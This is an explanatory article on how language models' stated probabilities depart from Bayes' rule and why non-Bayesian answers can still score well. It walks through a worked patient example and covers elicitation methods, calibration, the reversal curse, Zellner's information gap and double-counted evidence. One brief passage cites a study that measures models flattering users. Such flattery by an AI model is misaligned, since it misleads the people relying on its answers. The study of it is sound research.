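# Why a language model's probabilities can be useful without obeying Bayes' rule

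## What it means to ask a language model for a probability

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of one. It writes replies by drawing one token after another. People sometimes ask these models directly for a probability, such as how likely it is that a patient has a disease, that a bill will pass, or that an experiment favours a hypothesis. Evidence on such questions arrives a piece at a time, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how much each piece should change the probability.

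Language models often depart from Bayes' rule. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that non-Bayesian updates often did better on the task at hand than exact Bayesian computation.

### One patient, two answers

Suppose someone asks a model four questions about a disease. The first is how probable it is, before any test, that a patient has the disease. The model answers 0.10. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence. The second and third questions are how probable a certain test finding is in a patient who has the disease and in a patient who does not. The model answers 0.80 and 0.20. These are the likelihoods. In everyday English, "likelihood" can mean the probability of anything, but in statistics it means the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis.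 The test then shows the finding, and the fourth question is how probable the disease is now. The model answers 0.60.

Bayes' rule gives a different figure. With H for the disease and E for the finding, it runs:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

Applying Bayes' rule to the model's first three answers gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 80 of those show the finding. Of the 900 without the disease, 180 show the finding. So 80 of the 260 patients with the finding are ill, which is also 31%. The 0.60 is the stated posterior, the probability the model gives when asked directly after the evidence. The 0.31 is the computed posterior, which Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

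Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which is often handier. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. The patient starts at odds of 1 to 9. The finding is four times as probable with the disease as without it, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31, as before. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios because its hypotheses, such as who a speaker's favourite novelist is, had no complete list of alternatives, and a ratio compares only two at a time.

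Odds also show how far apart the two posteriors are. A probability of 0.60 means odds of 3 to 2, which is 13.5 times the prior odds, but the model's own likelihoods give a factor of only 4. The 0.60 may reflect a likelihood ratio more than three times as large, or a higher prior (about 0.27 would be enough). It may also not come from any calculation of this kind.

With several pieces of evidence, the posterior after each piece becomes the prior for the next. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) notes that simply multiplying in each new likelihood assumes the pieces are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. On that assumption, a second finding just like the first would raise the patient's probability from 0.31 to 0.64.

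The patient is invented, but *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment on 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. The researchers randomly split the measurements in each record into two groups. They asked for the probability of diabetes given the first group, then revealed the second group as evidence and asked again. They also asked for both likelihoods, so they could compare the stated posterior with a computed one.

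### Getting a number out of the model

Elicitation means getting a probability out of a model, and there are three common methods. Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate all three in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* with the question of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a number, so that a reply of "75%" is read as a probability of 0.75. But the model draws its reply at random from its token probabilities, so it could have given a different number. Stated numbers also cluster near 0% and 100%, which makes updates hard to study because favourable evidence cannot raise a prior of 100%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, and the share of answers at the extremes fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in all 15 model configurations. In 13 of the 15, the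 probability also moved 2 to 9 points further in the expected direction when the prompt introduced the same new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" rather than "Someone said that".

In the second method, the experimenter uses token probabilities instead of a written number. The prompt tells the model to answer T if the patient has the disease and F if not, and the experimenter looks at the probabilities of those two tokens before the model draws either. If T has 0.54 and F has 0.36, with the remainder on other tokens, the resulting probability of disease is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Keeling and Street object that a token is not a proposition. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing. The experimenter can add their probabilities together, but words like "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude, and it is unclear how much a 12% chance of "probably"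 should add to the total. Rephrasing the question also changes the token probabilities.

The third method, repeated sampling, asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives each answer. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the probability is about 0.95. The count depends on a setting called temperature, a number that divides the network's raw token scores before they are turned into probabilities. Near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and at high values its choice becomes close to uniformly random. A user can therefore make a model look surer by lowering the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice, but they find no positive account of why the spread of answers should track confidence.

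For an answer one token long, sampling at temperature 1 is a slow way of estimating the token probabilities. The sampled frequencies and the token probabilities can differ when the model writes out reasoning first. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the reasoning texts.

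One can also mix methods by asking for a stated number repeatedly and combining the replies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this works better than a single stated number in most settings. The exception was a dataset on which two models did worse, possibly because a few stray replies lower the combined confidence of a model that is nearly always right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds hedging phrases as a fourth signal, though the *Systematic Evaluation* found these phrases harder to turn into reliable numbers than stated figures.

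The method used to get a probability from a language model can change the result substantially. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed each model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was correct, and varied only the text in front of the answer when they read the token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the stated confidence or the token score. Pal and colleagues see no consensus on a best method and use several. If an audit takes the prior from token probabilities and the posterior from stated confidence, its results can't show whether a departure from Bayes' rule comes from faulty updating or from the switch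 in method.

### One conversation or several

Researchers can ask the model the four questions about the patient in one conversation or in four separate ones. Filbry and colleagues use both designs, which test different things. Separate conversations test whether the model's answers fit a single probability distribution when it produces each one without access to the others. A single conversation tests the weaker claim that the answers are consistent within one context, where the model can calculate from its earlier numbers.

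The order of the questions can change the probability a model gives. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and later that one of the two had performed surgery. They asked all the questions in one conversation, with the likelihood questions either first or last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a posterior of exactly 1.00 in all 210 sessions when the likelihood questions came first, and a median posterior of 0.95 when they came last. In nearly every session it put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, and with that likelihood Bayes' rule yields exactly 1.00. So the model matched the rule when it had already written down its likelihoods, and tended to fall slightly short when it had not. A study that puts the likelihood questions first will therefore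 report a more coherent model than one that puts them last.

### What "belief" means

Researchers commonly call these numbers the model's beliefs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which elicits priors, likelihoods and posteriors to study flattery of users, defines a belief as a probability estimate that the model reports, a "behavioral commitment", without assuming anything about an inner state behind it. That definition is enough for any question about Bayes' rule, because the rule only relates probabilities to one another.

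It is unclear whether a language model's stated probabilities reflect degrees of confidence in the full psychological sense. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states, but they judge the evidence inconclusive and add that current methods might miss the states even if they exist. Smolin and Wilder instead ask whether attributing confidence to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease, and inferred one hidden number per case from the replies. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of that number's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. A strong model's stated probability is therefore at least connected to its other answers about the same case.

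### Four things a probability can get right

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability and Bayes' rule. The answers 0.10, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.31 are coherent, but changing the last to 0.60 would make them incoherent. Coherence does not depend on whether the probabilities fit the facts. The classic test is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The agent should then be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for two tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs. It would spend 1.10 on the tickets and receive 1.

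Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies. Of all the patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.60, about 60% should have the disease. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into bands by stated probability and averages the gap between the probability and the actual frequency in each band. Filbry and colleagues call calibration "external and orthogonal" to coherence. In the running example, the 0.31 follows correctly from the model's inputs but will still be badly calibrated if those inputs are wrong.

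Accuracy on a case is how close the probability came to what happened. If this patient has the disease, the squared error of 0.60 is 0.16 and that of 0.31 is 0.48. If the patient is healthy, the errors are 0.36 and 0.10. The average of such squared errors over many cases is the Brier score, and lower is better. (Pal and colleagues also apply the name to the squared difference between the stated and the computed posterior. In that use it measures incoherence and involves no outcome.)

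Task performance is how good the answers or decisions based on the probabilities are, by whatever score the task uses. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a further test, and missing a case is r times as bad as testing a healthy patient. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, testing is the better choice when r × p exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder build some of their prompts on this threshold. With r = 2 the threshold is 0.33, so a doctor who relies on a probability of 0.60 orders the test and one who relies on 0.31 does not. With r = 4 it is 0.20, so both doctors order the test and the difference between their probabilities does not affect task performance.

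A forecaster can have the first two properties, coherence and calibration, and still be of little use. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a forecaster gives every patient a probability of 0.10 whatever the tests show, believing that every finding is equally probable in the sick and the healthy. These probabilities are coherent, because evidence with equal likelihoods should not change them, and calibrated, because 10% of the patients do have the disease. But they don't distinguish one patient from another, and with a threshold of 0.20 for ordering a test, the forecaster would never order one. If a finding actually occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.090, worse than the 0.075 of a forecaster who applies Bayes' rule to the finding.

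By the same arithmetic, the Brier score favours whichever of 0.60 and 0.31 is closer to the share of patients with the finding who actually have the disease. The incoherent answer, 0.60, scores better if that share is above the midpoint, about 45%, and the computed answer, 0.31, scores better if it is below. Bayes' rule can't determine which is closer, because the prior and likelihoods used to compute 0.31 are also the model's estimates.

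## Theory: how a posterior can be right while the likelihoods are wrong

### Four numbers and one equation

In the patient example, the disease and the finding can each be present or absent. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, and because these add up to 1, any three fix the fourth. A prior and two likelihoods carry the same information. If the prior is 0.10 and the likelihoods of the finding are 0.80 for ill patients and 0.20 for healthy ones, the probability of being ill with the finding is 0.08, ill without it 0.02, healthy with it 0.18 and healthy without it 0.72. The posterior must then be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

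A model that answers four separate questions can give any four numbers between 0 and 1. To be coherent, the four must satisfy Bayes' rule, but next-token training doesn't enforce this. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a text, and the training score is a sum over individual positions. No term in that sum compares replies to different prompts, so any coherence between replies is a by-product. If the people who wrote the text were incoherent, even a perfect predictor of it would be too.

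*Conditionally Specified Distributions* (Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia, 2001) presents a theorem, published by Barry Arnold and James Press in 1989, on when conditional probabilities from separate sources fit together. One table gives the probability of each hypothesis given each possible piece of evidence, and a second gives the probability of each piece of evidence given each hypothesis. The tables are compatible, meaning that some joint distribution yields both, if and only if they meet two conditions. They must have zeros in the same cells, and each nonzero entry of the first table, divided by the matching entry of the second, must equal a number that depends only on the hypothesis times a number that depends only on the evidence. The second condition follows from Bayes' rule, since P(H | E) / P(E | H) = P(H) / P(E) in any joint distribution.

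For two hypotheses and a finding that is either present or absent, with no zero probabilities, the conditionals are compatible exactly when two odds ratios are equal. The odds of disease with the finding, divided by the odds of disease without it, must equal the odds of the finding in the sick divided by its odds in the healthy. The patient's likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.20 are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so their ratio is 16. Suppose the model gives a probability of disease of 0.60 if the finding is present and 0.086 if it is absent. Those odds also have a ratio of 16, so the conditionals are compatible and imply a prior of 0.27. Only the stated prior of 0.10 is inconsistent with them. Now suppose the model gives 0.60 with the finding and 0.027 without it, where 0.027 is what Bayes' rule gives for the prior of 0.10. The ratio is then 54, and no prior can reconcile these answers with the likelihoods.

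An audit can't distinguish these situations if it covers only the case where the finding is present, because some prior always fits one stated posterior and two likelihoods when none of them is 0 or 1. The audit must also include a question about a patient without the finding to show whether only the stated prior is inconsistent with the other stated probabilities.

Incompatible conditionals don't describe any single population. A simulation can show this. It starts with a disease status, then alternates between drawing a finding from the likelihoods for the current status and drawing a new status from the posteriors for the current finding. With compatible conditionals, the share of draws with both the disease and the finding settles at the same value whether one counts after drawing a finding or after drawing a status. With 0.60 and 0.027, it settles at 0.17 if one counts just after drawing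 a finding and at 0.20 if one counts just after drawing a status. Arnold and colleagues warn about this dependence on order. They measure how serious an incompatibility is by searching for the joint distribution that comes closest to satisfying both tables.

### Learning one direction without the other

If training does not tie the probability of A given B to that of B given A, a model might learn one and not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report the best-known evidence of this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. Some statements put the name first and others put the description first, and each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 paraphrases. After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions,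 but it gave the right description for only 0.1% of names.

The failure also showed in the token probabilities. After training on names followed by descriptions, a model prompted with a description gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. This comparison is more tentative because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Models could easily reverse a statement when the original was in the prompt.

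*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the failure. It proves that when a simplified one-layer network is trained only on the forward direction, the correct reverse answer stays tied with the other candidates. Adding training sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about the relation, breaks the tie. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, adding such sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

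Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and have the network fill them in. Networks trained this way can answer reversed questions correctly, but only if the name the question asks for was sometimes hidden during training. When it was never hidden, accuracy fell from as high as 100% to 0% on all three datasets. Inside the network, the forward and reverse forms of a fact lay far apart, as if training had stored two entries, but the researchers searched only for linear connections, so a more complicated link is possible. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order rather than a failure to learn what an inverse relation is, since training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

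The gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning mode, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could reproduce in their original context. Reasoning mode cut the difference from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had learned the association but had trouble producing the answer unaided. Reasoning does not always help this much. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them. The model became much better at combining facts, but on pure reversals it stayed well below a model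 with the same facts in its prompt.

These experiments concern names and facts rather than probabilities. Going from "Barrington directed the film" to "the film's director is Barrington" requires no further information, although *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of a sentence does not always give its inverse. Going from the probability of a finding given a disease to the probability of the disease given the finding also requires a prior and a second likelihood. The reversal curse therefore establishes that a network can hold one conditional without the other, but not that models get posteriors wrong. A model that learned the two conditionals from different texts could state a posterior that does not depend on its stated likelihoods.

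### Zellner's information processing gap

Given a stated posterior that departs from Bayes' rule, one would like to measure the departure. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated an update as a process with inputs and outputs. The inputs are the prior and the likelihoods. The outputs are the posterior and the overall probability of the evidence, which is 0.26 for the patient. Zellner measured the information in each of these as the average of its logarithm, using the output posterior as the weights in the average. The information processing gap is the output information minus the input information. For two hypotheses and a stated posterior q, it is:

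gap = [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln P(E)] − [q ln(P(E | H) × P(H)) + (1 − q) ln(P(E | not H) × P(not H))]

With q = 0.60, the first bracket is −2.02 and the second is −2.20, so the gap is 0.18 nats, the unit of information when using natural logarithms.

The formula simplifies. P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) is just the computed posterior, so if c stands for it, the terms collect into:

gap = q ln(q / c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − c))

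This is the KL divergence from the stated to the computed posterior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the patient it is 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.31) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.69), which again gives 0.18 nats. Solomon Kullback pointed out the identity in a comment printed with Zellner's article. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the gap is zero for exact Bayesian updating and positive for every other update. Zellner had proved this by a longer route and described Bayes' rule as 100% efficient because it neither loses nor adds information.

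Zellner distinguished updates that lose some of the input information from updates that add something extraneous. The gap is positive in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred. A model that ignored the test and repeated its prior of 0.10 would have a gap of 0.12 nats. To find out whether a model reacted too much or too little, one has to compare the two posteriors.

The gap depends only on numbers the model supplied, which matters more for the choice between 0.60 and 0.31. Bayes' rule is optimal relative to its inputs, and it preserves whatever is in the 0.10, the 0.80 and the 0.20, including any errors. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, another commentator on the article, recalled a prominent critic of Bayesian methods who thought logical consistency unimportant because it gives no reason to believe a conclusion is sensible in practice. Jaynes hoped that a derivation from information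 processing would persuade such people. It is hard to see why it should, since processing a bad input efficiently doesn't make the conclusion any more sensible in practice than being consistent with that input does.

The statistician Bruce Hill took a position between these two. He thought it legitimate to revise a model after seeing the data, but that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule should explain where the departure comes from. In the cases he had in mind, people departed from the rule because they didn't really believe their model, and the remedy was to write down a better model and update using that. For a language model, this suggests that 0.60 might reflect better information about the disease than the likelihoods do, though it might not.

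In his reply to the comments, Zellner allowed for inputs of unequal quality. If the prior and the likelihoods get different weights in the measure of information, the best update is no longer Bayes' rule. When the weights multiply the logarithms, the posterior odds are the prior odds raised to one power times the likelihood ratio raised to another. The patient's prior odds of 1 to 9, raised to the power 0.45, are about 0.37. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of about 1.5, or a probability of about 0.60. The stated posterior is therefore consistent with giving the evidence full weight and the prior a little under half. But full weight on the prior and nearly double weight on the evidence also gives 0.60, and we can't tell from a single answer which of these, if either, describes the model.

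### When a likelihood is wrong

Chen and colleagues applied Zellner's gap to language models and concluded from the success of non-Bayesian updates that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified. A misspecified likelihood is one that differs from how the evidence really arises. Suppose the model is right that 10% of patients are sick and that 80% of the sick show the finding, but it estimates that 20% of healthy people show it when the true figure is 5%. Of 1,000 patients, 80 are sick and have the finding, and 45 are healthy and have it, so the true posterior is 80 / 125, or 0.64. The model's stated posterior of 0.60 is close to this, while the 0.31 computed with Bayes' rule from its prior and likelihoods is less than half the true value.

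The Brier score puts a price on each error. Let b be the true posterior, the share of patients with the finding who are ill, and let q be the number someone uses. The squared error is (1 − q)² for the share b who are ill and q² for the rest, so the expected score is b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q². Multiplying this out gives:

expected Brier score = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term is the error that remains even for someone who knows b, because knowing that 64% of such patients are ill doesn't identify which ones. The second is the excess error from using q instead of b. With b at 0.64, the excess is 0.002 for the stated posterior and 0.110 for the computed one. If the model's likelihoods are correct, b is instead 0.31, and the excess is 0.085 for the stated posterior and 0 for the computed one.

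| Healthy people who show the finding | True posterior | Excess error of 0.60 | Excess error of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as the model stated | 0.31 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 10.7% | 0.45 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.047 | 0.259 |

The model's four answers and the gap of 0.18 nats are the same in every row. Only the share of healthy people who show the finding changes. If that share is above about 10.7%, the computed posterior is closer to the truth, and if it is below, the stated posterior is closer. Measuring the incoherence more precisely would not show which posterior is closer.

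An error in the prior can have the same effect. If 27% of the patients who take this test have the disease, then 0.60 is correct and both likelihoods can be too. The model could easily make this error, because it may answer a question about "a patient" using the rate in the general population, but answer a question about a patient with a test result using the rate among people whose symptoms led a doctor to order the test.

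The usual arguments for coherence also don't show which of the four numbers to change. The Dutch book argument shows that incoherent probabilities are exploitable, and accuracy-dominance theorems show that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set would score better whatever the facts turned out to be. Replacing 0.60 with 0.31 restores coherence, but so does keeping 0.60 and lowering the 0.20 to about 0.06.

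Nobody knows b for a real patient, so the excess can't be calculated for a single case. Comparing the two posteriors across many cases with known outcomes doesn't require b, because the term b(1 − b) is the same for both and cancels when one Brier score is subtracted from the other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses this property to judge whether an instruction in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to the exact posterior. The same comparison can show whether stated or computed posteriors are closer to the truth on average for a given model and kind of question, although unlike a test of coherence, it requires known outcomes.

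### Bayesian prediction outside the training distribution

Theory gives a reason to expect language models to behave in a Bayesian way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) considers a network trained on text from a mixture of sources. Each source is a hidden Markov model, which produces text according to an unseen state that changes from step to step. To predict the next token well, the network has to infer the source from the prompt, and the best possible predictor does this by Bayes' rule. The paper's theorem concerns next-token predictions, not numbers that a model states in answer to separate questions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the theorem rests on specific assumptions about the sources and does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

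*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) examines prompts unlike the training data. Bayesian inference is generally not the best strategy on such prompts, because none of the candidate sources is the right one. Training also does little to constrain how a network behaves on them, so Bayesian behaviour may not carry over.

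Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A new sequence comes from a third coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the evidence favours the 80% coin over the 20% coin by 4 to the power 20, about a trillion to one. An exact Bayesian predictor therefore puts almost all its probability on the 80% coin and predicts heads with probability 0.80, and further tosses push it closer to certainty. A predictor that stopped at odds of 2 to 1 would predict heads with the correct probability, 0.60.

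In small-scale experiments, Ujváry and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are less prone than Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single source like this. They compare this behaviour to tempered Bayesian inference, which raises the likelihoods to a power below 1 so that evidence counts for less, and suggest the behaviour may be an advantage when the model is misspecified. In the coin example, a power of 1/40 would produce the ideal odds of 2 to 1, but working out that power requires knowing about the third coin. If a sequence did come from the 80% coin, the same tempering would make the predictions worse.

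Their second finding concerns prompts that are impossible under every source in the training data. For these prompts, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the posterior is undefined. The transformers could still continue them sensibly by combining rules they had learned separately. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that some rational-looking behaviour doesn't come from any form of Bayesian inference on the training data, even a generalised form.

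### Evidence that counts twice

A computed posterior can be wrong even if every likelihood used to compute it is right. Suppose a second finding, like the first, occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and the two always occur together because they are signs of the same swelling. The correct likelihood ratio for each finding on its own is 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which raises the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.64. But the second finding adds no information to the first, so the true posterior is 0.31. An estimate of 0.64 therefore has an excess Brier error of 0.110, as large as the error from the wrong likelihood above.

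The mistake comes from assuming the findings are independent, not from Bayes' rule. The rule uses the probability of the second finding given both the hypothesis and the first finding. That probability is 1 for sick and healthy people alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the second finding leaves the posterior unchanged. A researcher who multiplies separate likelihoods and compares the result with the model's stated posterior is therefore testing both the model's updating and the researcher's own assumption of independence. If a model correctly answered 0.31 after both findings, this test would still record a gap of 0.23 nats.

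Most real evidence falls between independence and duplication. Two newspapers, for example, may share a wire story and add some reporting of their own. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k sources are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and no number of sources is worth more than 2. Treating the ten as independent overstates the evidence more than fivefold, but counting them as one source discards nearly half of it. Shao and colleagues, who tested an instruction to count each source once, therefore treat over-discounting as just as much an error as double counting.

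Calculating this correctly takes many numbers. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full calculation needs the probability of each combination among the sick and among the healthy. Assuming independence reduces the 2,046 free numbers to 20, which makes the assumption attractive to anyone computing a posterior from a model's answers but also makes dependence easy to miss.

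### Judging directly or modelling the evidence

Statisticians faced the choice between a stated and a computed posterior long before language models, when they designed classifiers. A generative classifier learns how common each class is and what the evidence looks like within each class, then applies Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of the class given the evidence directly, without modeling how the evidence arises. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared a simple generative method, naive Bayes, with a simple discriminative one, logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each class. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each piece of evidence to get the log odds of the class.

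They found that logistic regression has the lower error with enough training data. The example of two medical findings that always occur together shows one reason. Naive Bayes learns the correct likelihood ratio of 4 for each finding but multiplies the ratios, so its posterior is 0.64 however many patients it learns from. Logistic regression learns from the outcomes of patients who had both findings, 31% of whom were ill, and adjusts its two weights until their combined effect matches that figure. It doesn't need to represent the dependence between the findings to get the posterior right. When the independence assumption is true, the two methods converge on the same classifier.

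Something similar may explain why a language model's direct answer can beat the one computed with Bayes' rule. Medical writing often goes from findings to a diagnosis, and it seldom reports how often healthy people show a particular combination of findings. A model could therefore estimate the diagnosis fairly well from a set of findings, but estimate only roughly how often healthy people have them. Likelihoods are even harder to estimate when the evidence is a piece of text. To give the probability of a page of clinical notes if the patient has the disease, a model would have to account for every detail on the page, including the doctor's style and the order of the entries. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the posterior, but a small error about an irrelevant detail can distort that ratio, whereas a direct judgement can ignore the detail.

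This is only an analogy, because Ng and Jordan studied classifiers trained for a known purpose on labelled cases, whereas a language model produces both its likelihoods and its posteriors with one network that was not trained specifically for either. They also found that naive Bayes levels off at a higher error than logistic regression but gets there with far less data, so it can do better on some small datasets. Similarly, where a model has seen few examples of a question answered directly but has good information about the mechanism, such as the published error rates of a laboratory test, a posterior computed with Bayes' rule should be more accurate than the model's direct answer.

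The generative direction can work better with language models, as in noisy-channel prompting. In ordinary prompting, the model reads a film review and predicts the label "positive" or "negative". In noisy-channel prompting, the prompt gives the label first, and the experimenter measures the probability the model assigns to the review after each label. The experimenter then picks the label that makes the review more probable, adjusting for the prior if the classes are unequally common. With only a handful of labelled examples in the prompt, this can give better and steadier results than asking for the label, partly because the model doesn't choose between the words "positive" and "negative", so a general preference for one of them affects the answer less. The likelihoods are also token probabilities for actual text, which the network learned to produce in training, whereas a stated figure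 such as "20% of healthy people" has no comparable basis.

### Errors that a threshold hides

An error in a probability affects task performance only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold, as with the doctor's decision about a further test. Many benchmarks score only whether a model picks the more probable answer, which means a threshold of 0.5. In the case where 5% of healthy people show the finding, the model's 0.60 and the true posterior of 0.64 both lead to the answer "ill", which is right for 64% of such patients. The 0.31 computed from the model's likelihoods leads to "healthy", which is right for 36%. If those likelihoods are in fact correct, "healthy" is right for 69% of such patients and "ill" for 31%.

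Now suppose the prior is 0.50 and someone again counts a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 twice. The correct posterior is 0.80, but double counting gives 0.94. Both probabilities lead to the answer "ill", so accuracy doesn't change, though double counting adds 0.020 to the expected Brier score and would mislead anyone who took 0.94 at face value. When the prior is exactly 0.50, repeating evidence can never move the probability across the threshold, because it only moves the probability further in the same direction. With a prior of 0.10 it can, as it did when double counting turned 0.31 into 0.64.

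Small errors near the threshold, by contrast, can change many answers with little loss of accuracy. If the true posterior is 0.51, a computed posterior of 0.49 changes the answer for every such patient, but the excess Brier error is only 0.0004 and accuracy falls only from 51% to 49%. A study that counts how often two methods give different answers would count all of these cases as disagreements, but none of the cases where one method gives 0.55 and the other 0.99.

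## Audits that compare a model's posterior with its own prior and likelihoods

### Measuring the disagreement

To audit a model's probabilities, a researcher asks the model for a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior, then applies Bayes' rule to the first three and measures how far the result is from the model's posterior. This doesn't require known outcomes, so Atwell and colleagues could use it even though two of their three tasks are moral and cultural judgments on which people disagree. Where outcomes are known, the researcher can also score the model's posterior and the calculated one against them, which is the only step that can show which is closer to the truth.

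Researchers measure the distance in different ways. Pal and colleagues average the squared difference between the two posteriors, and Chen and colleagues use Zellner's information processing gap. One could also divide the larger odds by the smaller. These measures can disagree about which of two discrepancies is worse, especially near 0 and 1:

| Stated posterior | Computed posterior | Squared difference | Gap in nats | Ratio of odds |
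|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.085 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.003 | infinite | infinite |

The patient's 0.60 and 0.31 are about ten times as far apart as 0.90 and 0.99 by squared difference, but closer together by the ratio of odds. The gap can also depend on direction. Under one such measure, stating 0.90 when the calculation gives 0.99 counts twice as much as the reverse. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) argues that Bayes' rule is the unique optimum in Zellner's framework only because of the measure of information Zellner chose.

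### Heuristic updates that beat exact ones

In a May 2026 study from Apple, Chen and colleagues treat a language model as an information processing rule, which takes in a prior and evidence and returns a posterior. One model can follow many such rules, because there are many ways to get it to take evidence into account. The researchers compared several and found that some gave Bayesian or nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to use a learned heuristic.

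It makes sense that the gap depends so much on how the posterior is produced. If a program gets the likelihoods from the model and does the multiplication itself, the gap is zero however badly the model reasons. A model that writes out the calculation before answering should also have a small gap. But if the model only reads the evidence and gives a number, that number need not agree with its likelihoods, which it may never have stated.

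The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact ones, so Chen and colleagues infer that the prior, the likelihoods, or both are misspecified. If both were correct, no other estimate could do better on average than the posterior computed from them.

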